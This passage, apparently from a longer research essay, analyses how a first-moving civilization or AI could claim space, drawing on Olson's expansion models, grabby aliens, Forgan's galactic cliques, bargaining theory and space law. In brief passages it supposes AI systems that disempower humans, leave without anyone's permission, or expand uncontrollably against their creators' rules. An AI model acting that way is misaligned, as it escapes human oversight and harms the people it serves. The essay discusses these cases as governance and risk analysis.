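The light from the neighbor's first launches has taken $D$ years to arrive, so the neighbor has a head start of $D$ years. It has already covered a fraction $v$ of the distance, although the observer can't see that yet. Setting $T = D$ in the formula puts the border $(1+v)/2$ of the way from the neighbor's home to the observer's. The table gives the observer's share of the line, along with final volumes calculated from Olson's equations for homes three billion light years apart. Volumes are measured in cubes a billion light years on a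 side.

| Speed of both | Observer's share of the line | Observer's final volume | Compared with having no neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 35% | 290 | 55% |
| 60% | 20% | 1,150 | 27% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 1,350 | 16% |
| 90% | 5% | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 120 | 0.6% |

If everyone's ships travel at the same speed, faster ships let the observer claim more space before cosmic expansion stops it, up to about 75% of light speed. Above that, the observer ends up with less, because the neighbor has had equally fast ships for three billion years. A late starter is therefore better off in a universe where physics or engineering keeps everyone's ships fairly slow, though this is not a reason for the observer itself to travel slowly.

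A more distant neighbor is hardly any safer. If it is twice as far away, the observer sees it as it was twice as long ago, so its head start doubles. Olson finds that the final volume differs by only a factor of about two between a neighbor just outside our supercluster of galaxies and one eight billion light years away.

With two visible neighbors, the observer may be trapped, meaning it runs into someone else's border in every direction. If both neighbors are three billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, the observer is trapped at expansion speeds above about 76% of light speed. If they are on opposite sides of the sky, 29% is enough.

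The model treats each expansion as a smooth sphere, although real probes would hop from galaxy to galaxy. Olson tested this simplification on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, allowing hops of up to 60 million light years. The shortest routes averaged only 1.1% longer than straight lines, so the smooth sphere is a good approximation. The ownership rule is harder to check. He argues that self-replicating probes should fill a galaxy much faster than anyone can cross the space between galaxies. That makes a shared galaxy unlikely at first, but a neighbor could still invade later.

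Olson's 2015 model adds civilizations that appear at random throughout the universe. In his default case, they expand at half the speed of light and have already filled about 88% of the universe. A civilization that starts today ends up on average with about 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes our own. That is about one part in 65,000 of the volume that light leaving now could reach. A civilization that started very early gets hundreds of times more. These numbers depend on an appearance rate that Olson chose for convenience, and he does not present the case as the most likely one.

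### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues tried to estimate how common such civilizations are. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. No new grabby civilization can arise inside its territory.

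Humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. In the hard-steps model, which Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, life has to get through several very unlikely stages before it becomes intelligent. If there are $n$ stages, the chance that life on a planet has passed them all by time $t$ grows as $t^n$. With six stages, a planet that stays habitable 10 times longer is a million times more likely to produce intelligent life. Some small stars last about 2,000 times longer than the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all intelligent life should appear in the distant future.

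Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by a deadline. If grabby civilizations soon fill the universe, a species like ours can arise only before they do, however long small stars go on shining. Their model has three parameters, each estimated from something people can observe:

- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. On average, the steps and the time left over at the end should all take equally long. Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests about four steps. Life took perhaps 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12. The model uses six as its middle estimate.
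- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from today's date, which the model treats as a random draw from the dates when such civilizations start. This doesn't require humans to become grabby, only that they might.
- The speed comes from the fact that we see no such civilizations. Their light arrives before they do, and the gap between the two is longer when they travel slowly. At low speeds we would probably be in that gap and see huge altered regions in the sky. The model therefore favors speeds above half of light speed and makes speeds below a third very unlikely.

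"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations now control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. It also estimates that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. The territory estimate assumes, as Olson does, that civilizations stop expanding where they meet and keep what they have. The rest of the model leaves open whether they then fight or respect the border.

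If the estimates are right, a first mover from Earth could control at most about a thousandth of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. The earliest civilizations tend to get the largest territories, and Earth's would not be among the earliest. But it would probably have the Milky Way to itself. At the middle estimate, we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if more than 10,000 civilizations never become grabby for each one that does.

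The hard steps are the weakest part of this argument. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether the model is needed to explain why humans appeared when they did. It proposes that intelligent life like ours was a more predictable result of evolution than the model implies. The paper doesn't claim to disprove the model, but if few or none of the steps were hard, our date would be much less surprising and there would be less need for the deadline to explain it.

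Another disputed assumption is that humans can treat the date at which they exist as a random sample. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Hanson and colleagues implicitly rely on the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from some group of observers, and the answer depends on the group. Under the rival self-indication assumption, you give more weight to theories on which more observers like you exist. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that this would favor a higher ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations. Observation can't easily settle which assumption is right.

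The model also assumes that every grabby civilization expands at the same speed. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which uses its own three-parameter model of cosmic expansion, defends such simplicity on the ground that each extra parameter gives critics something else to attack. That is reasonable for a first estimate, but the border formula shows how much a difference in speed could change the division of space between civilizations.

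### Could the first civilization rule the rest?

The first civilization in a galaxy might control it without settling all of it, if it could find each new civilization and impose its rules. The mathematician Thomas Hair proposed something like this in 2011, in a discussion of the zoo hypothesis, which says that aliens have agreed to leave Earth alone. Every civilization would have to follow such an agreement, because one alien ship or message would break it. Hair argued that the first civilization could be alone in the Galaxy for up to 300 million years. It could then greet each newcomer and teach it the existing rules, and the newcomers would pass them on.

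Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that Hair had considered when civilizations appear but not where. A civilization can influence the next one from the beginning only if its signal arrives before the next one is able to build a radio telescope. For each pair that appears one after the other, Forgan calculated

$$H = c^2(\Delta t)^2 - d^2$$

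where $\Delta t$ is the time between their appearances and $d$ is the distance between them. If $H$ is negative, even a signal at light speed arrives too late, and the chain of contact breaks.

He ran this test on 30 simulations of a sparsely populated galaxy, in which complex life needed unusually favorable conditions. The chain broke at least once in every run, although some gaps between civilizations lasted about 300 million years. The chain broke much more often in simulations of a more crowded galaxy. He concluded that several separate cultures were more likely than one.

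However, the paper seems to use a speed of light that is much too low. Forgan says a typical early value of $H$ in the sparse galaxy, about 2,000 in his units, gives a civilization about 50 million years to send signals before the next one can receive them. At the real speed of light, it gives only about 150,000 years. A gap of one million years should make $H$ about 94,000, yet he reports both gaps that long and almost no values of $H$ well above zero in the crowded galaxy. If the simulations contain the same mistake, they broke many chains that signals at the real speed of light would have kept intact.

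The effect is easy to estimate for his simpler model, in which $N$ civilizations appear at random in a ring around the Galaxy's center. Their dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5 billion years. Two random places in the ring are on average about 33,000 light years apart, so a signal takes about $s = 33{,}000$ years. The expected number of breaks is then roughly

$$\frac{N^2 s}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma}$$

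With 100 civilizations, the expected number of breaks is 0.06, so the chain would survive about 94% of the time. The expected number rises to about six with 1,000 civilizations and about 600 with 10,000. Forgan's conclusion therefore seems right for crowded galaxies but doubtful for sparse ones.

Forgan's later paper, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), models groups of civilizations instead of a single chain. The earliest civilization founds a group, and every civilization its signals reach in time joins. The earliest one left out founds another group, and so on. Each civilization has a limited lifetime, and two can be connected only if both still exist to communicate. The simulation covers a ring between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the Galaxy's center, with 30 runs for each set of assumptions.

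Forgan's simulations usually produced several groups, called "galactic cliques." In runs with 500 civilizations, a single group could form only if the average civilization lasted more than about 250,000 years after it began communicating. A single group was also more likely if the civilizations all appeared within a short period. This contradicts Hair's view that a long gap after the first civilization makes unity easier. If civilizations die out, the first is gone by the end of a long gap, before any other can hear from it.

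Forgan adds that cliques might later agree on common rules, or that one might force its rules on the others. But they would start with different ideas about what those rules should be.

### What self-replicating machines would change

Forgan's civilizations stay at home and send signals, and in the later simulation they eventually die. A self-replicating AI wouldn't have to stay at home or die out. It could put machines at every star and meet every newcomer itself, so contact wouldn't depend on each civilization passing on the rules to the next.

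In his earlier paper, Forgan thought physical visits essentially impossible in the sparse galaxy, because he assumed travel at humanity's current speed record, about a hundred-thousandth of light speed. At a tenth of light speed, probes could cross his ring in about 600,000 years. Even with 10,000 civilizations in the simpler model, the first and second civilizations appear about 350 million years apart on average, so the chance that the second appears before the first could have reached every part of the ring is about 0.2%.

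He also concedes that one early civilization could repair the chain if it lived long enough, though he considers this improbable. His 2016 paper finds that a single ancient, long-lived civilization still doesn't unite the Galaxy. That finding can't apply to a first civilization that never dies, because by his own test it would miss only the civilizations that appeared before its signals could reach them. In the ring modeled in the 2016 paper, signals take at most about 65,000 years to arrive.

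Self-replicating AI therefore makes Hair's proposal much more plausible, as long as the AI keeps working and its copies still agree about the rules hundreds of millions of years later. Forgan's simulations don't test either condition. Copies that gradually came to disagree could form cliques, just as civilizations with separate origins do, but all of these cliques would descend from the first mover.

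The AI would also have to contain newcomers once it found them. Suppose its nearest base is four light years from a planet whose inhabitants have just started building a Dyson swarm. Light from the first collectors reaches the base after four years, and a ship traveling at a tenth of light speed takes another 40 to get there. If the swarm doubles every eight months, it can double 66 times in those 44 years, which is more than enough to grow from a single square kilometer to full size. If it doubles every five years, it grows only about 450-fold, and the ship may still arrive in time.

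A large base could respond sooner with beams or projectiles. But an AI that wanted to keep its bases small and inconspicuous would need machines in every system where a rival might arise. It would also need to act before the rival launched probes, since each one that escaped could start another expansion.

### A region that only looks empty

The Milky Way may already be occupied. Grabby civilizations are visible by definition, but others may be hard to see because they have reasons to avoid being noticed or have no use for most of a star's energy.

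Ivliev's preprint gives an example of how little a quiet expansion would require. A civilization could reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years by launching one probe a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe made two or three others, there could be between a million and a billion machines within a few million years. They could observe and preserve information without building anything visible from another star. If the sky would look the same with or without such machines, its apparent emptiness is not evidence against them.

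Ivliev nevertheless argues that quiet machines should have left something in our solar system or near it. Since nobody has found anything, he infers that probably no old civilization capable of sending them arose close enough to reach us. The strength of this inference depends on how well people have looked. Ellery calls exploration of the solar system so far cursory and thinks traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon instead, where a visitor's nuclear reactors might have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. He also imagines that visitors left buried gifts in exchange for what they mined, perhaps including a machine that can build almost anything. Nobody has found evidence of either, but a camera in lunar orbit could easily miss both.

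Hart's point about exceptions is a better objection to quiet occupation, because every machine would have to stay quiet. A billion machines operating for a billion years would accumulate $10^{16}$ machine-centuries. For an even chance that none ever started an unrestrained expansion, the risk per machine would have to be about one in 14 quadrillion per century. The risk could be higher if the other machines might stop a defector, but they would have to catch every defector early. Finding a quiet galactic occupant would be good evidence for the third premise of the first-mover argument, because the occupant would have to be extraordinarily good at keeping its copies under control.

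Quiet occupants would also undermine some estimates of how common aliens are. Olson (2016), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion of life*, starts from the premise that the Milky Way is apparently untouched, which would be false if someone quietly occupied it long ago. From this premise, he calculates how often galaxy-spanning civilizations could appear in 81 scenarios. In nearly all of them, the nearest visible civilization is at least 250 million light years away. When civilizations spread at 90% of light speed, the expected number in view is less than one, however far astronomers can see.

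Hanson and colleagues consider a less extreme possibility, in which grabby civilizations change their territory in ways too subtle for us to have noticed from outside. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders in the sky. We could no longer use the empty sky to infer how fast these civilizations travel, but the rest of the model would still work as long as we could tell that we weren't inside their territory. If we couldn't, today's date might not be the date of an independent start.

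A fast expansion can go unseen even if it eventually becomes conspicuous. In one of Olson's scenarios, probes spread at 94% of light speed, and visible changes begin 800 million years after they pass. Civilizations have already transformed 98.8% of the universe, but a transformed region is visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space. Probes could already have passed through a galaxy whose inhabitants still see nothing unusual anywhere.

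The first AI to leave Earth might therefore find the solar system already occupied. An occupant that had been there for millions of years would have had far more time to prepare than any lead calculated so far would allow. It might have let humans develop only because they hadn't yet tried to use much of the solar system's matter and energy. In that case, the race between groups on Earth would decide which of them the occupant dealt with, and control of the solar system after that would depend on the occupant's goals.

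## Whether later systems could bargain, merge or share by agreed rules

An occupant that detects a newcomer could offer it resources to leave, give it part of the region, or agree to pursue some of its goals. If such deals were common, arriving late would matter much less than the first-mover argument implies. No AI systems have negotiated over real territory, so the evidence consists of game theory, some experience with human treaties, and untested proposals.

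### Why fighting is wasteful

The standard model comes from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments would ever fight, since war leaves them with less to divide. Suppose a region is worth $V$, a newcomer would win a war for it with probability $p$, and fighting would cost the newcomer $c_N$ and the occupant $c_O$. The newcomer can expect $pV - c_N$ from a war, so it should accept any larger share. The occupant can expect $(1-p)V - c_O$, so it should agree to any deal that leaves it with more. Both therefore prefer peace if the newcomer's share $x$ satisfies

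$$pV - c_N < x < pV + c_O$$

Say the region is worth 100, the newcomer has a 20% chance of winning a war, and each side would use up resources worth 10 in fighting it. War is then worth 10 on average to the newcomer and 70 to the occupant, so both do better if they agree on a share for the newcomer between 10 and 30. The width of this range, 20, equals the value of the resources the two sides would have used up in the war.

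| Newcomer's chance of winning | What war is worth to it | Shares that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | 0 to 15 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 to 30 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 80% | 70 | 70 to 90 |

In the top row, the newcomer would expect to lose more than it gained by attacking, so the occupant can safely offer it nothing. A newcomer can get a share by threatening to attack only if $pV$ is greater than $c_N$. An occupant with very strong defenses therefore has no need to bargain, and one with weak defenses keeps roughly what it could have won by fighting. Bargaining avoids the losses of a war, but the occupant still has an advantage from arriving first.

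The range of acceptable deals is wider if both sides dislike risk. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that a country leading in AI should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it. Suppose satisfaction grows with the square root of territory, so that four times as much is only twice as good. If the first system has an 80% chance of winning all the territory in a war, that chance is as good to it as a guaranteed 64%, and the newcomer's 20% chance is as good as a guaranteed 4%. Even if war caused no losses, both sides would prefer a deal that gave the newcomer anything between 4% and 36%. But an AI that values its last star as much as its first doesn't mind the gamble, so only the losses from war would deter it from fighting.

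### What the two sides could exchange

Offering a newcomer goods to stay away is difficult because goods take so long to cross interstellar space. The occupant could instead use its own resources for something the newcomer values, such as running minds that the newcomer wants to exist. That would satisfy a newcomer that cares about what happens in the region but not one that insists on owning it. Such concessions could also attract more newcomers. An occupant that gave up a fifth of its original resources each time would have nothing left after five concessions, so it might refuse the first newcomer to discourage others.

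Dividing the region is simpler, but territory lets its holder grow stronger. A newcomer with a few asteroids inside the occupant's system could use them to grow, and distance would no longer protect the occupant. The occupant might reasonably prefer to give up a star elsewhere.

Information is the easiest thing to trade, because a design can be sent by radio. A newcomer that left home later might know things the occupant doesn't. But the occupant can't judge a design without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to give anything in return. Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion suggests a possible solution to this kind of problem. Each side could send an AI delegate to negotiate, and the delegates would then forget everything except the agreed deal. Each side would have to be sure that the other's delegate had forgotten. The occupant would also have to check that the design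 contained no hidden attack. The trade would end once there was nothing left to invent.

Two AI systems could go further and replace themselves with a single successor that pursues both their goals. Neither would then be around to break the agreement. If the occupant has the stronger claim, they might build the successor to maximize

$$0.8\,U_O + 0.2\,U_N$$

where $U_O$ and $U_N$ measure how well each original goal is doing. This formula is a trap for the newcomer. If both goals improve in proportion to the resources spent on them, each unit adds 0.8 when spent on the occupant's goal and 0.2 when spent on the newcomer's, so the successor spends everything on the occupant's. To get a fifth of the resources, the newcomer should insist on a successor that maximizes $U_O^{0.8}\,U_N^{0.2}$, which is largest when the split is 80 to 20.

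Merging works best when the goals hardly compete. If the occupant wants starlight for computing and the newcomer wants planets left untouched, one successor can give both nearly everything they want. Merging is harder when neither can verify the other's goals, because a system could exaggerate or even change what it wants to get better terms. Each would also need proof that the other hadn't hidden a copy of its old self.

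A weak newcomer might instead accept the occupant's rule in return for a protected share. The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* makes a related proposal for humans and AIs on Earth. In its models, each side's best strategy by default is to destroy or permanently disempower the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging. The article argues that AIs with the right to own property, make contracts and sue would gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting. The same could be true of a newcomer under an occupant's laws. But the occupant would also run the courts, and could take everything back once it no longer needed the newcomer.

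### Why deals fail

Fearon found two main explanations for why rational opponents might go to war even if a deal is always available. Each side has reasons to misrepresent its strength, and neither may be able to commit to keeping a bargain.

Take hidden strength first. Suppose the occupant doesn't know whether the newcomer has a 20% or a 50% chance of winning. A weak newcomer would accept slightly more than 10, and a strong one would fight for anything less than 40. If the occupant offers 40, it avoids war and keeps 60. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when the newcomer is weak, but when the newcomer is strong it gets a war worth only 40 to it. If the occupant thinks there is a 30% chance that the newcomer is strong, the low offer is worth

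$$0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 40 = 75$$

on average. It therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of war. A strong newcomer could avoid this by showing its weapons, but that would help the occupant prepare against them. A forgetful inspector that reported only the odds would help here, if both sides trusted it.

Growth causes a different problem. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined industry, so a newcomer with a 20% chance has a quarter of the occupant's industry. If the occupant has stopped growing and the newcomer doubles every eight months, they are equal after 16 months. The newcomer can then demand at least 40, whatever it promised on landing. The occupant would be left with at most 60, while an immediate war is worth 70 to it. It attacks, even though both would have been better off if the newcomer had taken 20 and stayed small. In general,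 the occupant should attack early if

$$(p_2 - p_1)V > c_O + c_N$$

where $p_1$ is the newcomer's chance of winning now and $p_2$ its chance later. The same problem arises when the occupant is the one growing. If the newcomer's chance is about to fall from 20% to zero, the occupant will soon have no reason to keep paying it, so the newcomer may do better to fight at once.

Keeping the peace can also use up resources. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes on these models, lists this as a separate cause of war. In the example, if the two sides had to spend more than 20 in total guarding against each other, a war that removed one of them for good would waste less.

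Light delay makes promises harder to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a hypothetical trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl uses resources to make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which Andy values. In return, Andy runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps making hedonium for more than two million years before he finds out. He may never find out, because from that distance computers running copies of Earl look much like computers running anything else.

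A simple calculation shows how much distance matters. Say each partner pays 1 a year and receives something worth 2, and there is a constant chance $r$ per year that the arrangement ends for some other reason. A cheater saves its payment but loses the benefit once the news has traveled $L$ light years. Cheating pays if

$$rL > \ln 2$$

The threat to stop paying would fail against a partner 10 light years away only if the trade were quite fragile, with about a 7% chance of ending each year. Against a partner in Andromeda, a 0.003% chance per century is enough to make it fail. The threat could therefore keep partners at neighboring stars honest but would hardly work between galaxies.

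### Treaties that machines enforce

AI might solve the commitment problem if each side's own AIs enforced its promises. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill proposes that two countries build all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty, and let each other check that they have done so. To check, people or AIs would have to read a system's goals from its weights, which nobody can do today, though MacAskill thinks it possible in principle. In the growth example, the newcomer's own machines would then stop it from expanding beyond its 20, and the occupant would have no reason to attack. Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion adds that a jointly built "treaty bot" could enforce the agreement as a third party, even if both sides came to regret it.

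Verifying the treaty would be much harder than reading one AI's weights. The inspectors would have to find every machine that could fight and confirm that the AI they had examined was running it. They would have to check almost every asteroid, because a single hidden square kilometer of solar collectors could grow into a full Dyson swarm within decades. They would also have to stay in the region permanently, because reports take years to travel between stars.

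Better commitments can also cause wars. If the occupant could prove that it would never give up more than 11, a newcomer with a 20% chance of winning should accept 11, because fighting is worth only 10 to it. The newcomer has as much to gain as the occupant from committing first, in its case to take no less than 29. If both make these commitments irrevocably before hearing from the other, they must fight a war that neither wants. Light delay makes this more likely.

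*A nightwatchman on every probe* would avoid late inspections by putting the enforcer on board before departure. The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" and could not launch new probes without copies of it. At each star, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage over the settlers. It would stop them from seizing other people's territory, building weapons that could destroy the universe, or creating suffering on an enormous scale, but would otherwise let them govern themselves. It could also enforce contracts, so Andy would have to run the copies he promised.

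The nightwatchmen would have to be extremely reliable. If they all shared one design with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, there would be a 1% chance that every settled star had a flawed guardian. A hundred independent designs would make that practically impossible, but the chance that at least one was flawed would rise to

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Variety is safer if failures stay local, but a single good design would be safer if one rogue star could trigger vacuum decay. Forethought acknowledges this tradeoff and would probably oppose the whole proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

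Under this system, arriving first at a star would give a settler much less control of it. The people who wrote the rules, or could change them, would have some control of every star. But the system would bind only settlers whose probes carried a nightwatchman, so a rival that launched without one could still claim stars by reaching them first.

### Dividing space before anyone leaves

Groups on Earth could also agree in advance who gets what. MacAskill expects that without such an agreement, finders keepers will be the rule.

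| Rule | Who does best at the start | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finders keepers | whoever can launch first or fastest | encourages a race |
| Auction | whoever is richest when it takes place | turns temporary wealth into permanent territory |
| Equal shares | people who own little now | someone must decide who counts as a person |
| Allocation in stages | nobody gets everything at once | later rounds need an authority that everyone obeys |

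A simple example illustrates MacAskill's claim that the starting allocation shapes the final one, even with free trade. Two groups divide 100 young galaxies and 100 old ones. The first group spends three quarters of its wealth on young galaxies and the rest on old ones, and the second does the reverse. If each starts with half of both kinds, trade at market prices leaves the first group with 75 young galaxies and 25 old ones. If the first group starts with 90 of each, it ends up with about 96 young galaxies and 75 old ones. Trade gives each group more of the kind it prefers in both cases, but the first group ends up with 171 galaxies in the second case, compared with 100 in the first. Ordinary trade exchanges things of equal market value, so it can't undo an unequal start, although gifts can.

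There is some historical support for this. As the paper on the intelligence explosion points out, Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbors. The Russian state is still powerful, largely because of that land, though its government has collapsed more than once since. The example is much stronger evidence that a state's hold on territory can last than that any particular ruler or set of values can.

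Equal shares would give each person alive today about two of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. But MacAskill asks whether future people and digital people should get shares too, and what to do about people who don't want a galaxy. Digital people can copy themselves, so if each copy received a share, whoever copied fastest would get almost everything.

The LessWrong post *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that shares people can sell won't stay equal for long. It compares them to the vouchers Russians received when the state sold its companies after the Soviet collapse. Most people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. The post proposes banning all sales of space shares. That would keep ownership equal but would also block harmless exchanges like the one between the two groups above.

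Its other proposal is to allocate only the first 1,000 light years now and leave each later shell to a future competition or civic process. At the density of stars near the Sun, the first shell would contain about 17 million star systems, less than 0.02% of those in the Galaxy. Nearly all of the Galaxy would remain unallocated, and later rounds could correct earlier mistakes. But whoever held the first shell could launch probes into the second before anyone had decided who should own it. The scheme therefore depends on the first owners giving up the advantage of being closest.

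An announced division can also start a race before it takes effect. According to the post, if people expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they will take reckless risks to get more and oppose safety measures that slow them down. The post says the *AI 2040* team sees a similar danger in dividing the future by bargaining power.

All these schemes assume that property rights survive the arrival of superintelligence. *On Owning Galaxies* calls this a failure of imagination, because an AI with the wrong goals might leave no humans to own anything. A commenter replies that the survival of property rights is one of several plausible outcomes and worth planning for. That seems right, but the value of a legal claim to a galaxy would still depend on how well it was enforced.

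### What space law leaves open

The main existing agreement is the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967. Article II forbids nations to appropriate outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. On paper, then, a state does not gain ownership of a place by reaching it first. But according to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, people now dispute whether the ban also applies to private owners and to materials that have been extracted. GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?* also describes the status of extracted resources as unclear.

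A 2015 US law, the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, lets American citizens and companies own the space resources they extract, but disclaims any American ownership of the celestial bodies themselves. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws with similar aims. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights*, in the 2021 Economic Report of the President, defends such rights by arguing that nobody will invest without a claim on the returns.

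This distinction makes sense for a company that brings home a few tonnes of metal, but it works badly for self-replicating machines. A company that owns whatever it extracts can take apart a whole asteroid and own all the material without ever having owned the asteroid itself. A Dyson swarm would be made entirely of extracted material, and no rule limits how much sunlight one owner may collect.

The Artemis Accords, which NASA and the US State Department launched, apply the American view to cooperation in space. Under them, extracting resources doesn't in itself count as national appropriation, and signatories can set up safety zones around their operations to avoid interference. The Accords are still non-binding in 2026. More than 40 countries have signed, but not China or Russia, which have a rival lunar program with its own rules. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* calls a United Nations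 working group on space resources slow-moving. The 1979 Moon Agreement set stricter rules, but the biggest space powers never joined.

These rules may not restrain a first mover even on the Moon. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) reports serious concerns that the first nation to reach the Moon could keep others from establishing themselves there, despite the treaty. For example, a nation could exclude rivals by declaring a safety zone around the best ice deposit, without claiming to own the ground.

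Beyond the solar system, the law is clearer about ownership than about control. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) explains that the treaty limits territorial expansion but also requires states to oversee their private missions. A government could therefore be responsible for a probe at another star without being allowed to claim the star. It is unclear who would be responsible for the probe's descendants after a thousand generations, or for an AI that had left without anyone's permission.

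MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system, or claims there, conditional on international agreement. He expects little resistance, since few governments think such travel is near. 80,000 Hours also suggests that countries may be more generous about gains they don't expect to collect. But countries that agreed because they saw little at stake could quickly abandon the agreement once they were able to collect those gains.

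### Whether everyone should wait

If nobody knows the right rules yet, one option is to postpone settlement. Waiting would lose very little of the distant resources, because the affectable universe shrinks slowly. A star that shines for 10 billion years gives off only one part in 100 million of its light in a century. 80,000 Hours quotes Bostrom's argument that delays of years or decades matter far less than even a small change in the chance that things go well.

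Waiting would allow time to prevent irreversible mistakes. In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), Caleb Peppiatt proposes banning steps such as launching self-replicating probes until people have demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests waiting until technology is nearly mature, so that the designers know which weapons to guard against. Peppiatt's ban could become permanent, because it's hard to see how anyone could demonstrate safeguards for a whole galaxy in advance.

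A delay could start later and be temporary. MacAskill suggests restrictions that start only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or when AI progress speeds up dramatically, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat's members could renegotiate because they were all still there, but a probe that leaves during a gap between agreements can't be called back.

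Leaving space resources alone would lose much more within the solar system than in distant galaxies, because it would limit industry to the tiny share of sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill counts this limit as an advantage, because it would slow an industrial explosion that might otherwise be too fast to govern. A company that had invested billions in asteroid mining would disagree, as would a government that hoped to overtake its rivals. According to 80,000 Hours, commercial and military interests like these could make a serious delay infeasible.

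A delay also gives a head start to whoever breaks it. Suppose $n$ parties have agreed on equal shares, and a defector gets everything unless the others stop it, in which case it gets nothing. A party that cares only about its expected share will keep the agreement if the chance of failure is greater than

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

An agreement between two parties holds only if a defector faces a better than 50% chance of being stopped. With 10 parties, that chance must exceed 90%, so a fairer division among more parties is harder to protect. Risk aversion lowers these thresholds to 29% and 68% if each party's satisfaction grows with the square root of its territory.

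MacAskill is fairly optimistic about agreements to slow industrial growth on Earth, since each side could see the other's new power stations and respond in kind. A launch is different because one successful probe might be enough, and punishment could not bring it back. The energy needed for a slow launch would also be easy to hide. A large power station produces enough in half a day to bring Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe to 1% of light speed.

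But such a probe would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, and the others could overtake it with a faster one. Fast launches matter most and are harder to hide. Accelerating even one kilogram to 99% of light speed at 50% efficiency would use about 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. A treaty could therefore focus on large launchers and their power supplies, at least until someone had a space industry large enough for that much energy use to look ordinary. MacAskill thinks there may be only a few years between governments realizing that settlement is near and the first launches.
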